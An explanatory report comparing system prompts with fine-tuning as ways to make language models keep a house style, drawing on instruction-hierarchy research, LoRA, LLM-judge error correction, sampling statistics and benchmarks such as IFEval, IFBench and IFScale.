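# Enforcing output style in language models: system prompts compared with fine-tuning

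## What a system prompt and fine-tuning each change

Large language models have a default writing style that comes from their training. Developers who build products on these models often need a different style, such as shorter answers, a particular citation format, or a layout that other software can read. One of the two main ways to get it is to write the rules into a system prompt, a text that goes before the conversation and that the model should follow throughout. The other is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the style until it writes that way without being asked.

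Editing a system prompt takes minutes, and the change applies from the next request. Fine-tuning needs example data, computing time and someone who can run a training job, and it must be repeated when a rule changes. The main reason to fine-tune for style is that prompts don't always work. It also saves the cost of sending the prompt with each request.

Take a research institute whose chatbot answers readers' questions about its publications. The editors want every answer to keep to a house style of five rules:

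1. No em dashes.
2. At most 150 words.
3. No bullet lists.
4. Citations by author and year, as in "Okafor (2019)".
5. A plain tone.

The institute has to impose these rules itself. Model makers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, but OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

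### Where each method acts

A language model produces text in small pieces, or tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Write $s$ for the system prompt, $x$ for the conversation so far, $y$ for the answer and $\theta$ for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has set. The probability of a whole answer of $n$ tokens is then

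$$p(y \mid s, x; \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t}; \theta)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the answer that come before position $t$. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the same quantity as a sum of logarithms and treat the system text as simply the opening of the input.

A system prompt changes $s$ and leaves the weights $\theta$ as they were. Its effect lasts for one request, so the institute's software has to send the rules again with the next one. Fine-tuning changes $\theta$, which affects every request the new model handles, including any where nobody wanted the house style.

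Suppose the chatbot has written "The survey covered forty towns", and the unmodified model gives a comma a probability of 0.3 and an em dash 0.6 (these numbers are invented). Adding "Do not use em dashes" to the system prompt $s$ changes these probabilities without changing the weights, because each probability depends on all the preceding text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model computes different probabilities from the same text. Both methods make the em dash less likely, but neither removes it from the vocabulary.

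### Message roles

A language model receives a chat as one long sequence of tokens. Special marker tokens show where each message starts and which role it belongs to, such as system, user or assistant (the model's own replies). Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* gives an example in which the system message asks for the style of a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. A template, a piece of formatting code that comes with the model, joins the two messages into one string with a role label before each. It then adds the label that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes a reply that begins with "Matey".

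The markers are a convention that each model learns in training. Hugging Face shows two chat models that use different markers despite being built on the same base, Mistral-7B, and warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

Vendors do not agree on the names of the roles either. In the format that OpenAI (2025) documents for its open-weight gpt-oss models, the system message holds details such as the current date and the level of reasoning effort. The instructions that most people call the "system prompt" go in a separate developer message. When instructions conflict, the format ranks system above developer, then user, assistant and tool (the role for results from a search engine or other program). For the institute, the difference is only one of labels, and this report treats its house style as the system prompt whichever message contains it.

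A model gives the system prompt extra weight because its makers trained it to. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), who studied how reliably models follow system prompts, describe precedence, the principle that a system prompt overrides a conflicting user message, as "not directly programmed but learned". It is therefore open to error and manipulation. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives an example of the behaviour this training is meant to produce. A developer's message sets up a maths tutor that must not give away answers, and a user asks for just the solution to a quadratic equation. A model that ranks the instructions correctly factors the equation and leaves the last step to the student, while one that doesn't replies that x = −1.

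How well a model follows system prompts seems to depend partly on how much effort its developer puts into training it to do so. The published template for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, puts the system text before the conversation without a separate marker. In tests by Mu and colleagues, a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B with their extra training, beat R1 on every benchmark. They infer that following system prompts was not a major priority for DeepSeek. That seems fair, though the comparison cannot separate the effect of the missing marker from that of missing training examples.

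Software can enforce some rules outright by restricting which tokens the model can pick. OpenAI's guide to the gpt-oss format says that describing a layout in the prompt only influences the model. To guarantee the layout, the developer's own code has to apply a formal grammar at each step and rule out every token that would break the layout. The same method would work for banning em dashes, since a program can block any token that contains one, but it can't enforce a plain tone because no grammar can recognise one.

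### Supervised fine-tuning and its loss

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on pairs, each an example input with the output that the developer wants for it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes the result as a model that "more reliably produces your desired style and content". The training works by reducing a number, the loss, which for one example is the negative log-probability of the wanted output given the input:

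$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t}; \theta)$$

The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch of examples.

Suppose the editors' version of the sentence about the forty towns has a comma where the model gave a comma a probability of 0.3. That token contributes −ln 0.3 = 1.20 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the contribution falls to −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. The probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1, so the em dash, which used to have 0.6, can now have at most 0.1. Training on the comma therefore makes the dash less likely, even though the example contains no dash and doesn't state the rule.

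A 0.1 probability of a dash at each place that invites one is still high. If an answer has ten such places and they are independent, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of answers contain no dash. Getting to 95% takes a probability of about 0.005 at each place. The loss has no term for whether the whole answer is free of dashes. It adds up tokens one by one, while an editor rejects the whole answer for a single dash. The loss measures compliance with a word limit even less directly, because no particular word breaks the limit. To stay within it, the model has to learn when to produce the token that ends the answer.

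In fine-tuning, only the output counts towards the loss. Xiao and Zhu give the example of an input that asks for the square of 2 and an output that reads "The result is 4". The model processes the entire sequence, but the training program sets the loss on the question to zero. In a conversation of several turns, the loss covers every assistant reply but none of the user's messages. The institute's model is therefore trained to produce the editors' answers, not the readers' questions, which may contain many dashes.

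Xiao and Zhu also warn that heavy training on a narrow set of examples can make a model overfit them and lose some of its earlier abilities, a loss researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual precautions are to change the weights in smaller steps and to stop training early. A system prompt doesn't carry this risk because it leaves the weights $\theta$ unchanged.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning updates every weight and leaves the developer with a complete second copy of the model to store and run. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper variant, low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction to it, which it builds from two thin matrices:

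$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number the developer chooses. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ hold 65,536 each, so the developer trains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

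In exchange for this saving, the correction can act along only 16 independent directions out of 4,096. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a task needs few directions, and their results supported this. LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better on RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their tasks included classifying sentences, writing database queries and summarising conversations, so this is indirect evidence about house styles. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. At rank 4, with corrections to only some of the matrices, the file to store shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

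A developer can add the correction $BA$ to $W_0$ before deploying the model, which then runs as fast as the original. Alternatively, the developer can keep the correction separate and swap it in and out, so one base model can serve both the institute and a publisher with different rules. The trained style then affects only the requests that run with that correction in place.

Both kinds of fine-tuning require access to the weights or a vendor that will train them. According to OpenAI's guide, the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform, which no longer accepts new users. An institute starting today would have to use another vendor or a model whose weights anyone can download.

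### Three aims of training

"We fine-tuned the model to follow our style" can describe any of three kinds of project, which use much the same methods but different training data.

| Aim | System prompt in the training examples | Wanted outputs | Afterwards, with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in one style | None, or a neutral one | Answers in the house style, often by human writers | House style |
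| Training to obey system prompts in general | A different one in example after example | Answers that follow whichever prompt came with them | The model's default style |
| Distilling one prompt | None | Answers that a model gave while the house-style prompt was present | House style, about as well as the prompt achieved it |

The companies that make the models do most of the training for general obedience. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did it with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts (a poem, in Spanish, of 20 lines), spread the parts over messages of different rank, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. Mu and colleagues collected 1,850 system prompts that people had written for real assistants and generated about ten user messages for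 each, half of which conflicted with the prompt. They then trained with SFT followed by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

More recently, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training favours those that earn a reward. Short programs determined the reward by checking simple rules such as "no emoji" or "valid JSON", while another model wrote messages designed to make the trained model break them. GPT-5-Mini's score rose from 0.92 to 0.96 on a test that puts checkable format rules in the system prompt, which is close to the institute's problem. A separate score for how well users would like the style of its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

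These results show that training can make system prompts work better, not that a house style should be fine-tuned. If anything, they are a reason for the institute to stay with its prompt. A model with this training will follow "no bullet lists" for one customer and "always use bullet lists" for the next, while a model trained only on the institute's answers has not been trained to switch between such instructions.

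Distilling a prompt is closer to training in one style, except that the model produces the wanted answers itself while following the prompt. Wallace and colleagues used it for one part of their data. They had a model carry out tasks on texts with planted instructions, under an extra system message that told it to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the answers in which the model had followed the planted instruction anyway, and trained on the rest with the extra message removed. The institute could do the same with its five rules by generating answers with the rules in the prompt, then training on those answers without the rules. Filtering would matter just as much there, because if the prompted model still puts a bullet list in one answer in ten, training on unfiltered answers will teach the lists too.

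## Stating the style as rules that can be checked, and measuring compliance

Whichever method the institute picks, it needs a test of how often answers follow the house style. It makes sense to build the test first, because the same test works for both methods and writing it tends to expose rules that are too vague for either. The basic measure is the compliance rate, the share of outputs that satisfy a given style rule, or all the rules together.

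### What can check each rule

Code can check most rules about form. A short program can count words or search for a banned character, and a parser can check whether an output is valid JSON, a common data format. Checking tone or register (how formal the language is) requires reading the text, so developers mostly use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an output satisfies a rule. Only human readers can settle whether a text has a particular author's voice. If the institute wanted answers that sounded like its founder, it would have to mix passages she wrote with generated ones and see whether people who know her work could pick out hers.

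| House-style rule | Checker | What the editors have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| No em dashes | Code | Does a double hyphen count? What about a dash in the title of a cited work? |
| At most 150 words | Code | Do citations count towards the limit? |
| No bullet lists | Code | May an answer use a numbered list? |
| Citations by author and year | Code, for the form only | How should a work with three authors appear? |
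| Plain tone | LLM judge | What makes a tone plain? |

Until the editors answer these questions, the people who write the prompt, the training examples and the checker may each answer them differently. The question about tone is the hardest, but it gets easier if the editors break "plain" into smaller rules, such as no exclamation marks, no praise for the reader's question, and no words that a newspaper would have to explain. Code can check for exclamation marks, and a judge will probably apply the other two rules more consistently than it would apply "plain".

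When code can check a rule, it is a better choice than a model judge. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten checkable rules at once and scored the outputs with both code and GPT-4o as a judge. With five rules, GPT-4o passed 81.5% of the outputs on all of them, while code passed 57.4%. The gap widened with more rules.

Code can apply a rule too literally, though. An answer that opens with "Here is a summary:" may fail a rule about how the text should begin, even if the summary is fine. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses both a strict score and a loose score that ignores the first or last line and some formatting. The institute should use strict scoring because its readers see the whole answer.

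### Filtering out unsuitable rules

A rule can have a checker and still make a poor test. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, faced this problem when they built a benchmark of long conversations out of rules that real users had given to chatbots. A language model extracted the rules from a public collection of a million chats. Three LLM judges then tried each rule on 100 tasks for each of three properties:

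- A rule had to be satisfiable across many contexts. "Answer in at most 100 words" is, while a demand for a Python function makes sense only in programming tasks. Every judge had to accept the rule for at least 70% of the tasks.
- It had to be non-trivial. Small models answered the tasks without seeing the rule, and every judge had to find that at least 70% of the answers broke it. "Answer in proper English" fails here, because models do that anyway.
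- It had to be objective. Models answered with the rule in the prompt, and all three judges had to reach the same verdict on at least 70% of the answers. "Write a creative response" is the kind of rule this removes.

The final pool held 1,446 rules.

The institute can put its own rules through the same filters. If the unprompted model already avoids bullet lists in nine answers out of ten, rule 3 is close to trivial. It can stay in the house style, but it won't help much in judging which method works better. Such a rule could also pass the objectivity filter by chance, since three judges who each said yes at random 90% of the time would all agree on 73% of answers. When most outputs satisfy a rule, the editors should add some that break it before they treat agreement between judges as a good sign.

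### How far to trust an LLM judge

Canaverde and colleagues also measured how often judges were right. They paired 500 rules with 500 tasks and had two commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2, write one answer to each pair that followed the rule and one that broke it. Four candidate judges correctly classified 91.5% to 94.9% of the answers. They recognized 98.1% to 98.8% of the violations but only 84.9% to 91.1% of the compliant answers.

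The judges' true accuracy could be slightly lower or higher than measured. The violations were deliberate, which probably made them easier to spot than a model's accidental slips. But the researchers checked only some of the answers by hand, so some "compliant" answers may have broken the rule, and the judges would have been right to reject them.

A judge that rejects good answers makes a good system look worse than it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the arithmetic. Let $\theta$ be the true compliance rate, $q_1$ the probability that the judge passes a compliant answer, and $q_0$ the probability that it rejects a non-compliant one. The share of answers that the judge passes is then, on average,

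$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

GPT-oss-120B, the judge that Canaverde and colleagues chose for their main experiments, had $q_1 = 0.883$ and $q_0 = 0.988$. If 95% of the institute's answers really have a plain tone, this judge passes 0.95 × 0.883 + 0.05 × 0.012, or about 84%. Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that turns the 84% back into 95%:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

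To use it, the editors have to label a sample of answers by hand to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ for their own rule, and the uncertainty in those estimates widens the final margin. In one example from Lee and colleagues, it takes about 200 labelled answers to get an interval narrower than 10 points, although the judge in that example is weak and catches only 70% of the bad answers.

The editors could also correct the count with less mathematics by rereading only the answers the judge rejects, since it misses very few violations. In the example above, it rejects about 16% of the answers, and roughly seven in ten of those rejections are mistakes.

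Judges can also be too lenient. GPT-4o was far too lenient in the experiment by Harada and colleagues, so the institute has to measure its own judge. Collections of labelled examples help with choosing one. VIFBench, from *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), contains 820 outputs labelled for whether they satisfy their instructions. Its developers first tried LLMBar, an older collection that records which of two outputs is preferable, but found it unreliable for this purpose because the preferable output may still break a rule.

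### Proxy measures

A formula is cheaper than a judge, but it may measure the wrong thing. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, wanted a model to answer in a conversational tone. They counted an answer as conversational if its Flesch reading-ease score was at least 60. The score is

$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

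so it depends only on the length of sentences and words. "The bank shut. The shop shut. Then the school shut." scores about 119, and few people talk like that.

On ordinary text the formula may still be a reasonable proxy, since conversation tends to use short words. It is riskier to use when a model has been trained on text chosen for its high scores. Marquardt and Brule kept only training answers that scored 75 or more on the same formula. Fine-tuning on them would raise the score whether or not the answers became more conversational. The prompted model was instructed to use a conversational tone but was not trained on these answers. An institute that wants to use a formula should first check that readers' ratings rise with the score. It should also avoid choosing training examples with the same formula it will use to compare the two methods.

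### Combining rules and sampling outputs

Editors want answers that follow all the rules. If a model follows each of ten rules in 98% of its answers, and the failures are independent, it follows all ten in about 82% of answers (0.98¹⁰). With twenty rules, the figure is 67%. To follow all five of the institute's rules in 95% of answers, the model has to follow each one in about 99%.

Independence is a fairly pessimistic assumption. If no output broke more than one of the ten rules, the combined rate would be 80%, and if the failures always fell in the same outputs, it would be 98%. How each rule's 98% was measured matters more. Harada and colleagues tested multiplying the rates for individual rules on six models from 2024. When they measured each rule's rate with the other rules present, the product was within 2 to 4 points of the true combined rate on average. When they measured each rule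 alone, the product was off by 21 points for five rules and 34 for ten.

A rule can become much harder to follow when combined with others. In a companion test on code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 2% of the time when there were five others. Current models would presumably do better, but it's still safer to measure each rule with the complete house style in force.

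The rates are also estimates from a sample. For an observed rate $\hat\theta$ on $N$ outputs, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{N}}$$

which gives about 3 points for 95% on 200 outputs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula tends to make margins too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. At an observed rate of 100% the margin is zero, which is clearly wrong. One of the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can compute. For 190 compliant outputs out of 200, it runs from 91.0% to 97.3%.

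If a model breaks a style rule in none of $n$ test answers, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons this rule for complications that had not yet occurred, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. For example, if 300 answers contain no em dashes, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that all 300 would be clean. A chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a month could then produce about 100 with an em dash.

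These calculations treat the outputs as independent. Ten answers to each of 20 questions provide less information than one answer to each of 200 questions, because answers to some questions are far more likely to contain a dash or a list.

### IFEval and its successors

Public benchmarks give a rough idea of how well models follow checkable rules. The best known, IFEval, dates from 2023 and has 541 prompts with 25 types of rule, such as a maximum number of words. It is now so easy that it no longer separates the best models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 95.9% for GPT-5. The model's score was 18.3% lower on the paper's extended version, IFEval++, which gives credit only if a model passes all ten variants of a prompt.

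Dong and colleagues also varied the word limits in 48 of the prompts. For Qwen3-8B, a small model, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many of the cases fail. The institute should therefore test the 150-word limit directly rather than rely on a result for 100 or 200.

Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new types of rule for their benchmark, IFBench, and leading models of mid-2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. They concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types. That's plausible, but they also set out to write hard rules, such as requiring two statements for every question, so part of the drop is probably just because the new rules are harder.

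Scores have risen a lot since. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis's *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. General ability predicts the ranking poorly. Ai2 (2026), the organisation behind IFBench, reported in May that the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis's index of overall capability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that training for coding and tool use, which labs focus much of their effort on, rarely improves instruction following too.

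These numbers are poor forecasts of how well a model will follow a house style, because many of IFBench's rules are stranger than anything an editor would ask for, and they appear in the user's message rather than the system prompt. A model that scores 55% may still avoid em dashes almost every time. The institute will learn more from a test on two hundred of its own questions.

### What a fair comparison needs

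To compare a system prompt with fine-tuning, the institute should test both on the same questions, excluding any used for training or for revising the prompt. Using the same questions also makes a difference easier to detect. Suppose the prompted model passes 180 of 200 questions and the fine-tuned model passes 190. If each model had its own set of questions, the 5-point gap would have a margin of error of about 5.1 points, so it could be due to chance. On a shared set, the gap comes only from questions that one model passes and the other fails. If only the fine-tuned model passes 14 questions and only the prompted model passes 4, the margin falls to about 4.1 points, and the gap is less likely to be due to chance.

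A fair comparison requires as much work on the prompt as on the training data. A fine-tuning project may collect and filter thousands of examples, so comparing its result with a prompt written in five minutes mostly measures the difference in effort. The prompt writer should see the same example answers as the training team, be free to include some of them in the prompt, and get as many rounds of revision on a separate set of practice questions.

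If a judge scores the tone, its error rates may differ between the two systems, and applying a single correction to both can then give the wrong ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this in a comparison of how accurately two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions. In biology, a shared correction confidently put the less accurate model ahead. The judges in that test were poor. For one of them, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. GPT-oss-120B's figures from *SEQUOR* give 0.87, so a judge like that should cause much less distortion, but the editors should still label a sample from each system.

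The comparison also has to include the quality of the content, because a model can follow the rules better while giving worse answers. Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Tülu 3, a model with 8 billion weights, on checkable rules. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, models trained this way tend to prioritize avoiding repeated words over writing a good recipe.

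Marquardt and Brule checked content by turning each answer and a reference answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measuring how similar the lists were. That should catch an answer on the wrong subject, but it could easily miss a wrong date. It would be safer for the institute to have editors mark each answer right or wrong against the publication it draws on, without knowing which system wrote it.

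## Writing the rules into a system prompt

A system prompt can include every rule in the institute's house style, and a strong current model will follow most of them most of the time. How fully it complies depends on the wording, any sample answers, where the rules appear in the request, and how many other rules the prompt contains. Model makers publish advice on these factors and revise it with almost every release, but they rarely publish measurements, so the few independent experiments are worth knowing.

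### Stating the wanted form

In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises developers to tell the model what to do instead of what not to do. One example replaces "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for smoothly flowing prose paragraphs. (Markdown is the notation chatbots use for headings, bold type and bullets.) The positive version also rules out more formats. A model told not to use bullet lists can still produce a numbered list, a table or a string of one-line paragraphs, while "one or two paragraphs of prose" excludes all of them.

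Bans can still work. When Harada and colleagues gave GPT-4o one rule at a time, it obeyed a ban on commas every time and a ban on certain words 95% of the time, but wrote the required number of sentences only 73% of the time. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a more recent experiment in which Mittal combined rules about form with other tasks, such as arithmetic problems. Compliance fell by 2% to 21%, with the largest drop for rules about the end of the answer and almost none for bans. The institute can therefore keep "no em dashes" as a ban, as long as it also tells the model which punctuation to use instead.

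Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for a rule. Its guide suggests replacing "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. A model with that explanation can presumably avoid other unpronounceable symbols that the prompt doesn't list.

Capital letters are best kept for rules without exceptions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* reserves words such as ALWAYS and NEVER for things like required output fields, and recommends decision rules where the model has to use judgement. In the house style, the dash ban and the word limit have no exceptions, but plain tone is a matter of judgement.

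The style of the prompt can also affect the style of the answers. According to Anthropic, removing markdown from a prompt can reduce markdown in the output. If an institute pastes in its style guide with headings and bullets, the model may be less likely to follow the institute's third rule.

A system prompt that follows this advice might read as follows (the website's limitation and the sample answer are invented):

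> You answer readers' questions about the institute's publications. Write one or two paragraphs of prose, at most 150 words including citations. The website shows answers as raw text, so list markers and other formatting symbols would clutter the page. Name each source in the sentence by author and year. Use commas, full stops or parentheses, never em dashes. Begin with the answer, and choose words that a newspaper would print without explaining them. Here is a sample answer: "Rents rose faster in small towns than in cities, according to Okafor (2019). The survey covered forty towns, and most of the increase came after 2015."

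Some requirements belong outside the prompt. OpenAI offers a verbosity setting that makes answers shorter or longer overall, and advises developers who need JSON to use its Structured Outputs feature instead of describing the layout in the prompt. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject requests that supply the first few words of the answer, which older tutorials often recommend as a way to make the model continue in the same format. Anthropic recommends direct instructions or its own structured outputs instead.

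### In-context examples

The sample answer in that prompt is an in-context example, an output placed in the prompt for the model to imitate. Examples are most useful for qualities that editors recognise but struggle to define, such as tone. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, an undated page about its Gemini models, recommends always including examples and says that clear enough ones can replace the instructions. Anthropic calls them one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure.

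Google also advises using examples to show the pattern to follow, not one to avoid. By this advice, a second good answer would help the editors more than a bad answer full of bullets and labelled as bad.

The risk is that the model copies the examples too closely. Google warns that a model given too many examples may overfit its answers to them, and Anthropic recommends varying examples enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns. Willison (2026) describes a case of close copying in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. Anthropic's published system prompt for its consumer apps contains a sample request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and a sample reply that declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl. When Willison typed in the same request, Claude Fable 5.1 offered him a skateboarding axolotl in almost the same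 words. This shows how closely a model can follow a sample, but not how often samples affect answers to other questions, since Willison used the sample's own request. If all the institute's samples cite exactly one work and run to two sentences, it should expect many answers to do the same.

Newer models may need fewer examples in some areas. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that examples of tool use now limit its models, because the models stick to the kinds of use shown. But Anthropic's general guide still recommends examples for format and tone. The editors can check whether their own prompt needs the samples by running their test questions with and without them.

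### Order and placement

The order of rules in a five-rule house style probably matters little, because position seems to affect compliance only in long lists. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that most models followed rules near the start of a list more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better on later ones. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark with up to 500 instructions. According to Kutomanov, the models tested on it made errors about equally often in the first and last thirds of a short list. They made noticeably more errors on late instructions when the list had 150 to 200, but the difference disappeared at the highest counts, where errors were common throughout the list.

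For longer prompts, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggests covering, in order, the model's role, its personality, the goal, the criteria for success, the constraints, the form of the output, and when to stop. OpenAI presents this order as a starting point. It makes a prompt easier for editors to maintain, which may be reason enough to use it.

Mu and colleagues found that a model's ability to follow a rule in the user message did not always carry over to the same rule in the system message. They built a benchmark, System-IFEval, by moving the rules in IFEval's prompts into the system message and leaving the task in the user message. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93.8% on it, GPT-4o 78.1% and DeepSeek's R1 74.7%. A good result on ordinary IFEval, which puts everything in the user message, is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow rules in a system prompt.

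Those models date from early 2025 or before, but placement still made a difference in July 2026. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models with up to 160 rules at once, either in the system prompt or in the user message. At 160 rules, moving them to the user message raised compliance with individual rules by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 points for a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 points for a smaller Qwen, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Even with Haiku, there would be little reason to move a house style of five rules to the user message, because the rules would lose their precedence over whatever the reader types.

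Eliav also compared ways of laying out the list. Markdown and plain text gave similar results on most models, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's compliance at 40 rules was 18 points lower when the rules were written as prose than as plain lines. In many of those failures, the visible reply contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's private checking of the rules. A prose paragraph should be fine for five rules, but forty are better written on separate lines.

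A vendor can also change where the rules appear in the model's input, even if the developer changes nothing. OpenAI's programming interface has a top-level field for instructions, and according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, models from GPT-6.2 onwards receive its contents after the rest of the input. OpenAI now advises developers to put stable rules in a developer message at the beginning, where they can also be cached, and to use the field only for guidance about the current request. An institute that keeps its house style in the field and upgrades without editing its code should rerun its compliance test, because the model will receive the rules in a new position.

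For inputs of more than about 20,000 tokens, Anthropic recommends placing long documents near the top of the prompt, above the question, instructions and examples. If the chatbot loads whole publications into each request, the editors could test putting the house style after the publications.

### What happens as rules accumulate

House styles tend to grow, since every complaint from an editor suggests another rule. In early 2025, models could not reliably follow long lists of rules. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a real text-adventure game and added between 1 and 20 conditional rules, each requiring a specific piece of text when the player took a certain action. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek V3 and R1. All five handled a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules rose towards 20. The test involved no hostile users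 or long conversations. The real system prompts they collected contained about five such rules on average, and many had far more.

In a separate test, adding a list of banned words to prompts that already contained other rules made the cases significantly harder for Llama 3.1 8B. The added list remained a problem after the model was trained on realistic system prompts.

In July 2025, IFScale tested far more instructions at once. Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked models to write a business report, with each instruction requiring a particular word, and raised the number of instructions from 10 to 500. At 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of the words. Some reasoning models, such as o3, were almost flawless up to a threshold and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily from the start.

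These numbers are now out of date. In May 2026, the software company Arize repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. It reran three of the original models and got similar curves. Current models included all 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750. GPT-5.5 still included 99% at 5,000, apart from one dip. Some models also failed differently, by refusing the task or using up their entire output allowance on reasoning before they wrote the report.

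Arize's results don't show that a system prompt can now contain 2,000 style rules. Including a word is one of the easiest instructions to follow because the model only has to do it once, whereas a word limit or a ban applies to the whole answer. Arize also reports the share of instructions followed, not the share of answers that follow every instruction.

Eliav's experiment is closer to the institute's problem. Every prompt contained five rules about form: a word-count range, a required first word, a required closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs and no exclamation marks. The remaining rules required or banned particular words. The table shows the share of short essays that satisfied every rule, as checked by code.

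| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Having more rules to break explains only part of this decline. If every rule had the same independent chance of being followed, Sonnet 5's results would imply a rate of 99.4% per rule with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. The average should have risen, because the rules Eliav added concerned single words and were easier than the five about form. The extra rules seem to have made the others harder to follow. One likely reason is that required words take up space in an essay of limited length.

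The kind of rule matters as much as the number. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on up to 12 simultaneous rules of 36 types. The strongest model fell below 50% success at seven rules, and 12 of the 15 did so at three or fewer. These results are far worse than Sonnet 5's 94% at ten rules. Harder rules are the obvious explanation, but the models and the scoring also differ. Each added rule about structure, which often needs continuous tracking, reduced capability about twice as much as each added rule about individual words. The house style's word limit needs continuous tracking because the model has to plan for it from the first sentence.

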